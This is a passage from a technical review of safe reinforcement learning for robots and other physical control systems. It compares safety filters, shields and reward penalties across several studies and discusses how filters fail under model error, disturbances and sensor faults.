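The Lagrangian version only had to count violations, not predict how a footstep changes the speed. Walker violates the limit often before it is trained to respect it, so the method had plenty of examples to learn from, which it would not have had if violations were rare. Its 3.3% violation rate still means 33 violating steps in a 1,000-step episode, which would be unacceptable for a hard constraint.

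HalfCheetah shows how much the weight of a penalty matters. Plain SAC earned a reward of about 7.7 per step by running fast, while the filtered robot earned 2.3. If slowing down reduces reward by up to 5.4 per step and avoids a penalty of only 1, the policy with the highest return keeps running fast despite the penalty. On Walker, the reward gap between plain SAC and the Lagrangian version is only about 1 per step, and the same penalty removed most of the violations. A larger weight might have worked on HalfCheetah. The Lagrangian version should have found one automatically, but its violation rate stayed at 97.7%, probably because its settings did not suit this robot.

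Designers can still use the size of ρ, because it is available before training starts. A filter of this kind is unlikely to work if the margin for model error is as large as the distance the machine normally keeps from its limit.

### A safety layer that learns how the machine moves

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) reports a much clearer win for the safety layer. The layer, which Goodall calls a shield, is a backup check like the one in the previous section. It simulates the backup controller for up to 100 steps, and the simulation must end in a known control-invariant set.

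The simulation uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty for each prediction. At every simulated step, the layer computes an ellipsoid of likely states, which must lie entirely within the limits. Where data is sparse, the ellipsoids are large, so the layer is conservative.

Goodall tested ten tasks with five training runs each, and compared the layer with CPO and with PPO-Lag, both of which had a cost limit of 0.01. The table gives the estimated probability of a safe episode at the end of training, with the average return in brackets, for six of the tasks:

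| Task | Safety layer | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright on a cart | 100% (200) | 100% (200) | 91% (188) |
| Same cart, different reward | 100% (31) | 98% (152) | 81% (171) |
| Drive a weak car up a mountain | 100% (91) | 99.5% (−30) | 88% (73) |
| Reach a target behind an obstacle | 100% (23) | 94% (15) | 0% (34) |
| Drive to a target under a speed limit | 100% (23.0) | 97% (22.9) | 0% (22.9) |
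| Hop on one leg without falling | 100% (1,000) | 98% (1,005) | 0% (624) |

The layer also reached 100% on the other four tasks. Two older safety layers, MPS and DMPS, did too, but they had the exact equations of each machine and ran without disturbances or sensor noise. CPO was perfectly safe on only two of the ten tasks and PPO-Lag on only one.

Goodall says the comparison is not directly fair, because the layer starts with a backup controller and an invariant set, while CPO and PPO-Lag had neither. For the cart and the mountain car, software computed the controller and the set from each machine's equations, so the engineer already knew the dynamics that the Gaussian processes had to learn from data.

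The learning algorithms differ too. The policy behind the layer trains inside the Gaussian-process model, while CPO and PPO-Lag learn only from steps on the real system. The layer's higher return on the mountain car may therefore come from the model rather than from the safety check. As in Kushwaha and Biron's study, the version with the layer also has safety in its training objective, because a simulated run ends when it breaks a limit and all later reward is zero.

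The speed-limit task shows why PPO-Lag's failures are hard to interpret. PPO-Lag broke the limit in every episode but earned no more return than the safety layer. The table reports undiscounted return, which hardly depends on when the vehicle arrives, but training maximises discounted return, which favours arriving sooner. Without disturbances, a vehicle needs about 32 steps if it obeys the limit and 17 if it accelerates all the way. With γ = 0.99, arriving 15 steps later lowers the value of the arrival bonus by 14%. PPO-Lag started with a multiplier of 10 on violations, and a well-tuned version should have been able to outweigh this modest incentive to speed. The 100% failure rate therefore suggests a problem with this particular setup more than a limit of the method.

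Some of the layer's successes are also less impressive than they look. On the hopping robot, it intervened at every step because the invariant set was tiny compared with the robot's normal range of movement. The backup controller therefore earned the entire return of 1,000, which is the reward for not falling over. On the cart with the different reward, the return with the layer was only a fifth of CPO's. It isn't clear what that reward was, because the main text describes a target velocity, while the appendix describes thresholds on position and on the pole's angle. Two other obstacle tasks have different goals, but CPO's return in the table is identical on both, and so is PPO-Lag's, which may be a copying error.

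In the study's most informative test, Goodall switched the layer off after each update and ran the learned policy on its own. The policy was still unsafe at the end of training, although it had no violations with the layer on. Both runs used the same policy, task and training history, so the difference must come from the layer. The test shows that the layer prevented violations the policy would otherwise have caused, but not that a well-designed penalty would have failed to prevent them.

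The layer allowed violations early in training, when the Gaussian processes were poorly calibrated. The guarantee is also weaker than a hard constraint. For the mountain car and the hopping robot, whose episodes can last 1,000 steps, the theoretical lower bound on the probability of a safe episode is only 90%.

### Three kinds of layer with the same safe set

An older benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues is fairer than either of these studies in one respect, because all three of its safety layers used the same control-invariant set and so none had better information. They tested replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point. They trained five learning algorithms with each layer and without one, ten times each, and random disturbances acted on both systems.

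All three layers prevented every violation. The policies without a layer still violated the constraints during training, even after their returns had levelled off. With a layer, policies earned more reward early in training and learned about as fast or faster, probably because they had fewer commands to explore.

Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement by a random safe command earned more reward on the quadrotor than projection or masking. It also intervened much less often than projection, even though projection changes each command as little as possible. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection puts the command on the edge of what is safe. In the next state, the set of safe commands is then often very small, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can shrink it to almost nothing. The cart has the same problem at the edge of its safe set, where its only safe command is full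 braking. Small numerical errors at this edge also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so the controller needed a fallback.

The intervention rate for masking is not comparable with the rates for replacement and projection. For those two, it is the share of steps at which the layer changed the command. For masking, it is the average size of the set of safe commands, relative to the set's size when the quadrotor hovers at its target.

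The best results came from combining a layer with a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward whenever the policy proposed an unsafe command. For both replacement and projection, this gave the highest return and the lowest intervention rate of the four ways of recording experience they tried. The average return also exceeded that of the policies without a layer.

However, the benchmark has no version that uses only a penalty for violations, so it can't show whether a layer beats reward-based safety. Kushwaha and Biron's study has that version but lacks one with the layer alone. Their results can't simply be combined, because the two studies use different tasks, limits and models. Krasowski and colleagues also tested only stabilisation, where the target stays still and lies well inside the safe set. A reference that runs along the limit would make a layer intervene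 far more often, and the ranking of the three might change.

### The comparisons side by side

In every row of this table except the last, the first two figures in each cell are for the reward-based methods and the last is for the safety layer. For Kushwaha and Biron's tasks, the reward-based methods are the penalty and the Lagrangian version, and violations are given as shares of time steps. For Goodall's tasks, the reward-based methods are CPO and PPO-Lag, and violations are given as shares of episodes.

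| Study | Task | Information for the reward-based methods | Information for the safety layer | Violations | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kushwaha and Biron | Cart, tracking | Training experience | Random transitions and a hand-designed barrier | 18.3%, 33.2%, 0% (conflicts with other figures) | 89.3, 20.8, 97.0 |
| Kushwaha and Biron | Quadrotor, tracking | Training experience | The same, with vertical speed in the barrier | 0.7%, 1.5%, 0.4% (about 13% by cost) | 192.7, 194.3, 170.6 |
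| Kushwaha and Biron | Walker, speed limit | Training experience | Random transitions and a hand-designed barrier | 13.1%, 3.3%, 37.0% (about 7% by cost) | 2,826, 2,801, 2,607 |
| Kushwaha and Biron | HalfCheetah, speed limit | Training experience | Random transitions and a hand-designed barrier | 97.8%, 97.7%, 82.8% (about 19% by cost) | 7,267, 6,781, 2,290 |
| Goodall | Target behind an obstacle | Training experience | Backup controller, invariant set and noise levels | 6%, 100%, 0% | 15.3, 34.2, 22.9 |
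| Goodall | Target under a speed limit | Training experience | Backup controller, invariant set and noise levels | 3%, 100%, 0% | 22.9, 22.9, 23.0 |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Quadrotor, hovering | No reward-based method; plain learning only | Model, invariant set and disturbance bounds | Some without a layer, none with one | Highest with a layer and a penalty for unsafe proposals |

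## Does a safety layer cost tracking performance, and should the controller be trained with it?

A safety filter can lower the tracking score in two ways. It blocks some commands that would have followed the reference more closely, and no safe controller can avoid that loss if the reference breaks the limit. It can also disrupt a policy trained without it. Training with the filter on reduces the disruption, but the resulting policy may be useless when the filter is off.

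### Why an unaware policy keeps pushing against the limit

Suppose the cart's reference stays at 1.05 m and its limit is at 1 m. A policy trained without a filter drives the cart toward 1.05 m. The filter stops the cart at the limit, but the tracking error is still 5 cm, so the policy commands forward motion again at every later step. If the filter can only accept a command or brake fully, the cart may alternate between accelerating and braking, as it did under the backup check (+1, +1, −2, +1, −2 and −2 m/s²). This rapid switching, called chattering, wastes energy and strains the motors.

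Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure how abruptly the command changes by dividing each change by the length of a time step, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. The cart's three jumps of 3 m/s², with steps of 0.1 seconds, give √(3 × 30²) ≈ 52. A policy that anticipated the filter could score zero by braking steadily at 0.23 m/s². It would stop in almost the same place but take 1.3 seconds instead of 0.6.

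A filter can also hurt performance without any chattering, because the closest safe command is not always the best one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show this for Q-learning. As an example, suppose two motors push the same platform, with thrusts u₁ and u₂ and a tracking cost of

10(u₁ + u₂ − 2)² + (u₁ − u₂)²

Without the safety constraint, the best command is a thrust of 1 from each motor, which has a tracking cost of 0. If safety requires u₁ ≤ 0.5, the filter changes (1, 1) to (0.5, 1), which raises the tracking cost to 2.75. The best safe command is about (0.5, 1.41), where the second motor compensates for the first and the tracking cost is only 0.91. The filter doesn't output this command because it minimises the change to the original command rather than the tracking cost.

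For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe command with the lowest learned cost, instead of choosing from all commands and then projecting the choice onto the safe set. Algorithms such as PPO adjust the policy directly, so training has to account for the filter.

### A figure eight that crosses its limits

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor with 12 state variables. It had to fly a figure eight in five seconds, with 50 control steps per second. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure eight, so part of the path was outside them. Speed, tilt and rotation rate also had limits.

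The policies learned with PPO. The reward at each step was exp(−2e²), where e is the distance to the reference in metres, so the highest possible return was 250. The baseline policies trained without a filter, and some of them lost a penalty β at every step with a violation. The other policies trained with a predictive filter, which corrected their commands and also rejected starting states from which it could find no safe plan. Their training reward was

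r − α‖u_proposed − u_filtered‖²

so larger corrections cost more. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried four values each of α and β (including β = 0), with five training runs per value, and tested every policy from the same 100 safe starting states. Returns in the table exclude all penalties, and ± marks the reported spread.

| | No filter or penalty in training | Best violation penalty (β = 0.1) | Trained with filter, α = 1 | Trained with filter, α = 10 |
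|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps with a violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Return with filter on | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 14.0 |
| Return with filter off | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| Chattering score with filter on | 16.4 ± 17.0 | 4.7 ± 2.9 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 3.8 ± 3.0 |
| Computing time per training step | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms | 13.5 ms |

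Even with the best penalty, the drone violated a limit at two thirds of its training steps, and a penalty ten times as large raised the share to 74.5%. With the filter, the share was 0.22%, and those violations came from slack in the filter's constraints.

With the filter on, no policy violated a limit in any of the 500 evaluation episodes for each setting, even if it had trained without the filter. The filter did not guarantee this result, because it allows slack. With the filter off, every type of policy violated the limits, though less often when α or β was larger. The lack of violations with the filter on was therefore due to the filter rather than the training method.

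### How large is the gain in return?

With the filter on during evaluation, training with it gained 13.9 points over plain training and 3.8 points over the best penalty. Both gaps are smaller than the spreads of 14 to 17 points, but those spreads combine variation across the 100 starting states and the five training runs. Every policy faced the same starting states, so variation from them largely cancels out in a comparison. Even the 3.8-point gain could be real if all the variation came from the starting states, but if it all came from the training runs, the standard error would be about 9 points for the smaller gap and 10 for the larger one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't separate the two sources, so the gain over the best penalty is uncertain.

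All of these policies were evaluated with the filter on, so the results show how well a filter works with policies trained in different ways, not how a filter compares with a penalty. Training with a violation penalty recovered 10.1 of the 13.9 points, perhaps because it taught the policy to propose fewer unsafe commands. It also gave smoother flight than training with the filter at α = 1, the setting with the highest return. At α = 10, the policy trained with the filter flew slightly more smoothly than the one trained with the best penalty and earned about the same return.

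The highest return with the filter off was 229.0, from a policy trained with β = 0.01. The best filtered return was 14.9 points (6.5%) lower, but the unfiltered policy may have gained some of those points by crossing the limits. The position limits can explain only part of the gap, because a drone could satisfy them by flying a figure eight 5% smaller, which would lose at most 2.6% of the reward at any step. The rest could come from the other limits, the filter's safety margins or imperfect training.

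### Dependence on the filter

The policy with the best filtered return, 214.1, earned only 31.2 without the filter. To see why, suppose the cart's reference moves to its limit and stops there. A policy that always proposes full acceleration can track this reference well behind a filter, because the filter does all the braking. Training on the tracking reward therefore doesn't teach the policy to brake, and without the filter it drives past the limit.

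A correction penalty discourages such reliance on the filter. Without the filter, the average return was 11.2 with α = 0.1 and 210.7 with α = 10, the latter matching the return with the filter. Raising α from 1 to 10 lowered the filtered return by only 3.4 points, a small loss if the filter might ever be off. However, the unfiltered returns at α = 10 had a spread of 50 points, so some of those runs must still have gone badly, and the penalty does not make the policy safe without the filter.

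### Computing time and real flights

The predictive filter made each training step about five times slower, but the policy trained with it reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than the one trained without it. In this simulator, training with the filter therefore took about twice as much computing time to reach that return. On a real machine, where each step takes a fixed amount of time, the smaller number of steps would matter more.

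For the flights on a real Crazyflie, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained in a slower simulator that also ran the drone's internal software. There the filter raised the time per training step only from 14.4 to 16.4 ms. Violations occurred in 47.7% of training steps with plain training, 14.3% with a violation penalty of 1, and 6.3% with the filter and α = 1. Although the filter was on throughout, it allowed far more violations than in the earlier experiment because this simulator also had random noise and varying dynamics.

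The drone then flew a flat figure eight with the filter on, five times for each training setting. The average return, out of a possible 375, was 263.5 after plain training, 311.7 after training with the violation penalty, and 316.1 after training with the filter at α = 1. As in simulation, the penalty recovered most of the return that plain training had lost, and gave smoother flight than training with the filter at α = 1 (a chattering score of 143.8 versus 199.9).

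The real flights are weaker evidence about safety. The largest measured error of the filter's model was 0.1267, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues designed the filter for errors of up to 0.0515 because of outliers, so the drone could deviate more from the plan than the filter allowed for. They also report no violation count for these flights.

### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an ideal filter doesn't lower the return that a safe policy can eventually reach. Write φ(s, u) for the filter's output when the policy proposes command u in state s. An ideal filter meets two conditions in every state of the largest control-invariant set:

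- φ(s, u) always keeps the machine in that set
- φ(s, u) = u whenever u already does so

Suppose a policy trained with this filter earns a return within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment. According to the theorem, when the policy is run with the same filter, its return is also within ε of the best that any perfectly safe policy can earn.

The proof compares two equations for the best long-run return V(s). In the filtered environment, the policy may propose anything, so

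V(s) = max over all u of { r(s, φ(s, u)) + γE[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows the filtered command. Without the filter, the best safe policy satisfies

V(s) = max over safe u of { r(s, u) + γE[V(s′)] }

When the cart is at 0.8 m and moving at 0.8 m/s, the safe commands run from −2 to −0.94 m/s². As the proposed command varies from −2 to +2, the filter's output covers exactly this safe range. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of commands and have the same solution. When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, there is only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal. A policy and its filter send the same commands to the machine whether the filter counts as part of the environment or part of the controller, so the policy's return is the same in both cases.

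The proof would still hold if the filter replaced every unsafe command with full braking instead of the closest safe command. A policy trained with the filter in place can also learn to avoid the filter's poor choice for the two motors by proposing (0.5, 1.41) itself, which the filter leaves unchanged.

### How much the assumptions exclude

The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, not with the best policy overall. If the reference crosses the limit, an unfiltered policy can still track it more closely.

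It also requires the largest control-invariant set, which can be computed for few machines. A filter built on a smaller set, such as the cart's backup check with braking at only 1 m/s², doesn't meet this requirement. The same proof shows that training can reach the best return this filter permits, but the cart will remain slower than necessary however long it trains.

The theorem also requires the filter to give the same output whenever the state and the proposed command are the same. As stated, it doesn't cover Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter, whose output can depend on what happened earlier because it sometimes falls back on a stored plan. It also doesn't cover Goodall's safety layer, whose output changes during training because it updates its model as data comes in.

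The result applies to the limit of training for algorithms that provably converge, such as Q-learning with a finite table of states and enough exploration. Neural networks generally have no such proof. The filter must also be on during training. When Oh and colleagues say that the policy can be unaware of the filter, they mean that the policy receives no information about it, not that the filter can be added after training without loss.

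### The theorem's experiments

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. In one task, the car drives to a goal among pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it follows a circle as fast as possible, also inside a wall. Both filters use neural networks that learned a fallback manoeuvre and a safety value for each state.

The rollout filter simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback manoeuvre and requires the car to come safely to a near standstill. The value-based filter uses the learned safety value instead of simulating. Both filters were compared with CPO and with SAC whose episodes ended at the first violation, using five training runs per method.

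Policies trained with the rollout filter committed no violations during training on either task. The value-based filter allowed some because its network makes errors, but fewer than CPO or SAC. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the rollout filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher return than any other method. The theorem doesn't predict this advantage. Oh and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the filter steering exploration away from the wall.

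The comparison leaves out the training of the filters themselves. Their networks trained for two million steps beforehand, and violations during those steps are not counted. The methods compared had 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. Oh and colleagues also describe model sizes as identical across methods, but their appendix lists layers of 64 neurons for CPO and 256 for the others.

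The rollout filter can also test each command in a copy of the environment, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce outside a simulator. The circle lies inside the wall, so good tracking and safety hardly conflict, which makes the task easier for a filter than a figure eight that crosses its limits.

### Which command should the algorithm store?

When the filter changes a command, the training algorithm can store either the proposed command or the filtered one with the reward. PPO has to store the proposed command, because its updates depend on how likely the policy was to choose it. Suppose the policy proposes commands around +1 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the filter changes one to −0.94. The policy's probability density at −0.94 is about e⁻⁴⁷ times its peak, so an update that treated −0.94 as the policy's own choice would make no sense.

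Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC and TD3, can store either the command the policy proposed or the filtered one. If they store only filtered commands, they learn nothing directly about what happens when the policy proposes an unsafe one. Storing the proposed commands creates a different problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing.

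With the cart at 0.8 m and 0.8 m/s, the filter changes commands of −0.9, 0 and +2 all to −0.94. All three lead to the same reward and next state, so training does not favor any of them. Suppose the best safe command is −1.5. A policy that proposes +2 would have to lower its proposal to reach it, but the filter still applies −0.94 after a small reduction, so an accurate estimate of the long-run return is flat there. The policy can get stuck proposing +2.

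### Penalties on corrections

A penalty on the size of the correction makes an action of +2 worse than 0, and 0 worse than −0.9, so the policy has a direction in which to improve. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the algorithm also accounts for future corrections, and the policy can learn to approach a limit more slowly to avoid a later correction.

A fixed penalty for every intervention is harder to tune. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried several values on a simulated robot that had to press buttons among obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not reduce interventions, but a penalty of 0.1 made the policy avoid them so strongly that its return fell drastically. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiment, raising α from 0.1 to 10 changed the filtered return by at most 3.4 points. The tasks differ too much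 to compare directly, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also found that the squared correction worked best of the penalties they tried.

Thumm and colleagues propose checking each command before the robot starts it, to make an emergency stop halfway through less likely. Their policy issues commands that last for several control steps. The method checks whether the robot could carry out the entire command and then stop safely. If not, it looks for another command that passes the check.

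Correction penalties can also worsen tracking when the best command lies at the edge of what is safe. If a policy aims exactly at that edge and exploration adds noise with standard deviation σ, the filter corrects half of its commands, and the average penalty per step is ασ²/2, or 0.125 for α = 1 and σ = 0.5. The policy can avoid most of the penalty by staying further from the edge, but this worsens tracking if the reference runs along the limit.

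Results from Markgraf and colleagues fit this explanation. Penalties clearly helped A2C, an algorithm related to PPO, to balance a pendulum and stabilise a quadrotor, tasks where the target lay well inside the safe set. Penalties slightly reduced A2C's return in a navigation task where the shortest route passed close to obstacles.

### Projection in the environment or in the policy

So far, the filter has been part of the environment, so the algorithm discovers its effects only through experience. Designers can instead build the filter into the policy as a final layer, and let the algorithm calculate how a change in the proposed command would change the filtered one. By the chain rule, each update to the policy's parameters then contains the factor

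∂u_filtered / ∂u_proposed

For the cart at +2, this factor is zero, so the update is also zero. With the two motors and the limit u₁ ≤ 0.5, only the u₁ part of the update is zero, so the algorithm can still improve u₂ but can't bring u₁ back from an unsafe value.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best possible return, and that they produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which estimate the value of states but not of individual commands.

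The two designs differ for TD3, which improves its policy by following the slope of a neural network that estimates the value of each command. Aliasing makes the exact value flat, but the network's approximation errors usually leave some slope, which can help move the policy out of the flat region. When the filter is inside the policy, however, the missing part of the update is exactly zero, whatever the network estimates.

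Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on the pendulum, the quadrotor, the navigation task and a building heating task that balanced comfort against electricity costs, with seven training runs per setting. Without any remedy, TD3 did slightly better on the pendulum when the filter was inside the policy. On the other three tasks, it did clearly worse with this design, and several training runs failed to converge.

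They then tried two remedies for the version with the filter inside the policy. One adds the squared correction to the training objective at each step, which can pull a proposal only to the edge of the safe commands. The other trains a second network to predict future correction penalties, and can also move proposals further inside. On every task, at least one remedy matched or beat the version with the filter in the environment and a correction penalty. The second network worked better than the first remedy on three tasks but worse on navigation.

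However, training with the filter inside the policy took 3 to 12 times as long as with the filter in the environment. The filter inside the policy also had more chances to do well, because Markgraf and colleagues report the best of four penalty weights for each method, and it was tested with eight combinations of remedy and weight, compared with four for the filter in the environment. For most tracking controllers, it therefore makes sense to start with the filter in the environment and a modest correction penalty.

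### Training with a filter and running without one

Some designers want to use a filter only in training. A walking robot may have little computing power to spare, and noisy sensors can give a filter the wrong state. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, train with a barrier filter and add this term to the reward:

min(ḣ + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u_proposed − u_filtered‖² / σ²) − 1

Here α is the barrier gain, and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with the correction. The first part is negative when the proposed command violates the barrier condition. The rest falls towards −1 as the correction grows.

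They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a square area with obstacles. These are the shares of 1,000 random test environments in which it reached the goal:

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

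Training with only the filter and then removing it was worse than training with no safety measures. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found the same dependence on the filter with small correction penalties. The reward term prevented most of this dependence, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

These results don't clearly show how much training with the filter improves the policy when it runs without the filter. The policy trained with both the filter and the reward term scored only 0.8 percentage points higher than the one trained with the reward term alone, less than the standard error of about 1.2 points from the test environments. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to training and testing, the gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7% compared with 87.6%). Chance variation in the test environments would not usually produce a gap that large, but the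 paper doesn't report repeated training runs, and another run could change the result. The filter did speed up learning and prevent violations during training, which a violation penalty alone would not have done.

The task is also easier than the cart's, because the robot's command sets its velocity directly, so it has no braking distance. Yang and colleagues also applied the method to a real humanoid robot. Without a filter, it walked around obstacles even when its operator's command would have led to a collision, and it climbed 30 cm high stairs where a policy trained without the method stumbled. They describe individual runs of the humanoid but give no failure rate, so we can't tell from these runs how often it would break a hard limit.

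## When does an external safety layer fail?

A machine can cross its limits even with a safety layer switched on. The layer's guarantee assumes that its model is accurate, that disturbances stay within a known bound, that the measured state is correct and that commands take effect on time. It also assumes that the machine starts inside the protected set and that the engineer has specified every limit. If any of these assumptions is false, the layer may let a dangerous command through.

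### The model is wrong

Suppose the cart's brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s², while the layer's model assumes 2 m/s². At 0.8 m, the layer allows speeds up to 0.89 m/s. The real stopping distance at that speed is v²/3.2, or 0.25 m, so the cart passes the 1 m mark at 0.4 m/s and stops at 1.05 m. Designing the layer for 1.6 m/s² prevents this but lowers the highest allowed speed at that point to 0.80 m/s, even when the brakes deliver the full 2 m/s².

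An engineer can find the error by comparing predictions with measurements. In each 0.1-second step of full braking, the model predicts that the cart will lose 0.20 m/s, but it loses only 0.16 m/s. This error always has the same sign, whereas noise would cause errors in both directions. Ordinary driving may never reveal the error. If the reference never requires more than 1.5 m/s² of braking, the cart can follow it perfectly with either set of brakes. *Physical AI* points out that small tracking errors don't prove that a model is valid.

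A layer with a wrong model can still be better than none. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test with deliberately reduced friction. The learned part of the system assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0, and the test lowered the real value without changing any of the system's models. These are the results for 16 obstacle layouts at 4 m/s:

| Friction | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached goal, planner alone | Reached goal, with filter |
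|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Zero failures in 16 layouts is still compatible with a true failure rate of 17%. The paper reports p = 0.07 for the safety difference at the lower friction. If this p-value comes from the usual exact test for paired results, the filter's one failure must have been on a layout that the planner alone completed safely.

The filter used slack at 0.16% of steps with the correct friction, 1.4% at 0.85 and 1.0% at 0.70. More frequent use of slack is therefore a useful warning that the model no longer fits, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

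Real robots have such errors even when no one introduces them. In the hardware experiments of *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the humanoid's mass was 96 kg in the model but 102 kg on a scale. If the cart were also 6.25% heavier than in its model and had the same braking force, its stopping distance would grow from 20 to 21.25 cm. The humanoid's filter is designed so that a bounded model error can push the state only a bounded distance outside the safe set. The experiments tested the filter while the robot balanced on one leg and while an operator controlled it remotely near obstacles.

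Another remedy is adaptive control, which adjusts the controller while the machine runs so that the machine behaves like a known reference model. The filter then enforces safety on the reference model. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) points out that the filter still needs a margin for the difference between the machine and the reference model while the controller is adapting. Adaptation also can't overcome physical limits such as maximum braking force.

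### Margins for model error

A robust margin makes the filter's condition stricter to allow for prediction errors, as ρ did in the Koopman filter. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) shows that the original condition holds for the real machine if the real barrier value never falls below the predicted one by more than the margin.

For the cart, the barrier is h = 1 − p − v²/4, where p is position and v is speed. At 0.8 m and 0.8 m/s, one step of full braking should leave h at 4 cm. The weak brakes leave it at 2.6 cm, so a margin of 1.5 cm covers the error. But at the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, even full braking leaves the predicted h at zero, so no command meets the stricter condition. When the brakes are weak, replacing v²/4 with v²/3.2 in the barrier is therefore better than adding a margin.

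When the size of the error is unknown, the engineer can estimate the margin from held-out data, as in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. The theoretical guarantee there relies on split conformal calibration, which sorts N recorded prediction errors by size and uses the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the margin. With N = 2,000 and α = 5%, this is the 1,901st smallest error. The next error then exceeds the margin with probability at most 5%, provided it comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

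That condition usually fails once a policy starts learning. Suppose the engineer records random driving in which the cart rarely exceeds 0.3 m/s, and the model's error grows with the square of the speed. An error of 1 mm at 0.3 m/s becomes 16 mm at 1.2 m/s. If the policy learns to drive at 1.2 m/s, the error will exceed the margin almost every time, even though the margin was calculated correctly for the recorded data. The Koopman paper acknowledges this problem and recommends comparing new errors with the margin during training. It also suggests reweighting old data or updating the margin as errors arrive. An updated margin may come too late for a hard constraint, because the first large error can cause a violation.

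An ordinary statistical test repeated at every step will eventually give a false alarm. The certification paper avoids this by using e-values, which measure the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a suitably built sequence of e-values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks.

### A small chance of failure at every step

Suppose the margin is too small at only 0.05% of steps. The chance that a run includes at least one such step is at most the sum of the chances for each step. This union bound holds whether or not the errors are independent.

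| Steps in the run | Union bound | Chance if steps are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 25% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 63% |

At 2,000 steps (40 seconds at 50 steps per second), the upper bound on the probability of a violation is 1, which is true of any event. The actual probability may be much lower, because errors tend to cluster and a large error does no harm when the machine is far from its limit. But the calibration doesn't guarantee a lower probability.

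A stronger guarantee requires far more data. To cover 1,000 steps and two barriers with a total failure chance of 2%, the chance per step and barrier must be 0.001%. With 2,000 recorded errors, the formula then requires the 2,001st, which doesn't exist, so the margin is infinite. No command could satisfy the constraint, because the next barrier value would have to exceed a bound that includes the margin. The Koopman paper says the opposite, that the constraint would be trivial to satisfy. A finite margin would require about 100,000 recorded errors.

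### Disturbances exceed the assumed bound

An external safety layer can fail when disturbances or model errors are larger than it was designed for. A layer designed for gusts of up to 0.2 m/s² lets the cart move at 0.85 m/s when it is at 0.8 m. If a steady gust of 0.5 m/s² reduces the available braking to 1.5 m/s², the cart stops at 1.04 m, past the 1 m limit. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' tests on a real drone, the largest measured model error was about two and a half times what the filter allowed for.

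A bound based on past gusts can fail on a longer run. Suppose the gusts are independent and normally distributed, and the cart takes 50 control steps per second. Gusts will exceed a bound of three standard deviations about four times a minute, and a bound of five about once in 19 hours. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about rare events in general, and recommends that probabilistic guarantees cover a finite period, such as the length of the mission or the battery life.

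A prediction error close to or beyond the bound is the warning sign, even if the machine was far from its limit at the time. The engineer can either raise the bound to 0.5 m/s², which lowers the highest speed at 0.8 m to 0.77 m/s, or stop using the machine in strong wind.

### The measured state is wrong

If the position sensor reads 0.75 m when the cart is at 0.8 m, the layer allows 1 m/s, and the cart again stops at 1.05 m. If the speed sensor reads 1 m/s when the cart is moving at 1.1 m/s, the cart needs about 5 cm more to stop than the layer calculates.

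These failures are hard to find in the layer's log because the log contains the same wrong measurements. It may show that a cart stopped exactly at its limit even though it went past. Detecting the error requires an independent measurement, such as from a camera system in the laboratory or a switch at the 1 m mark.

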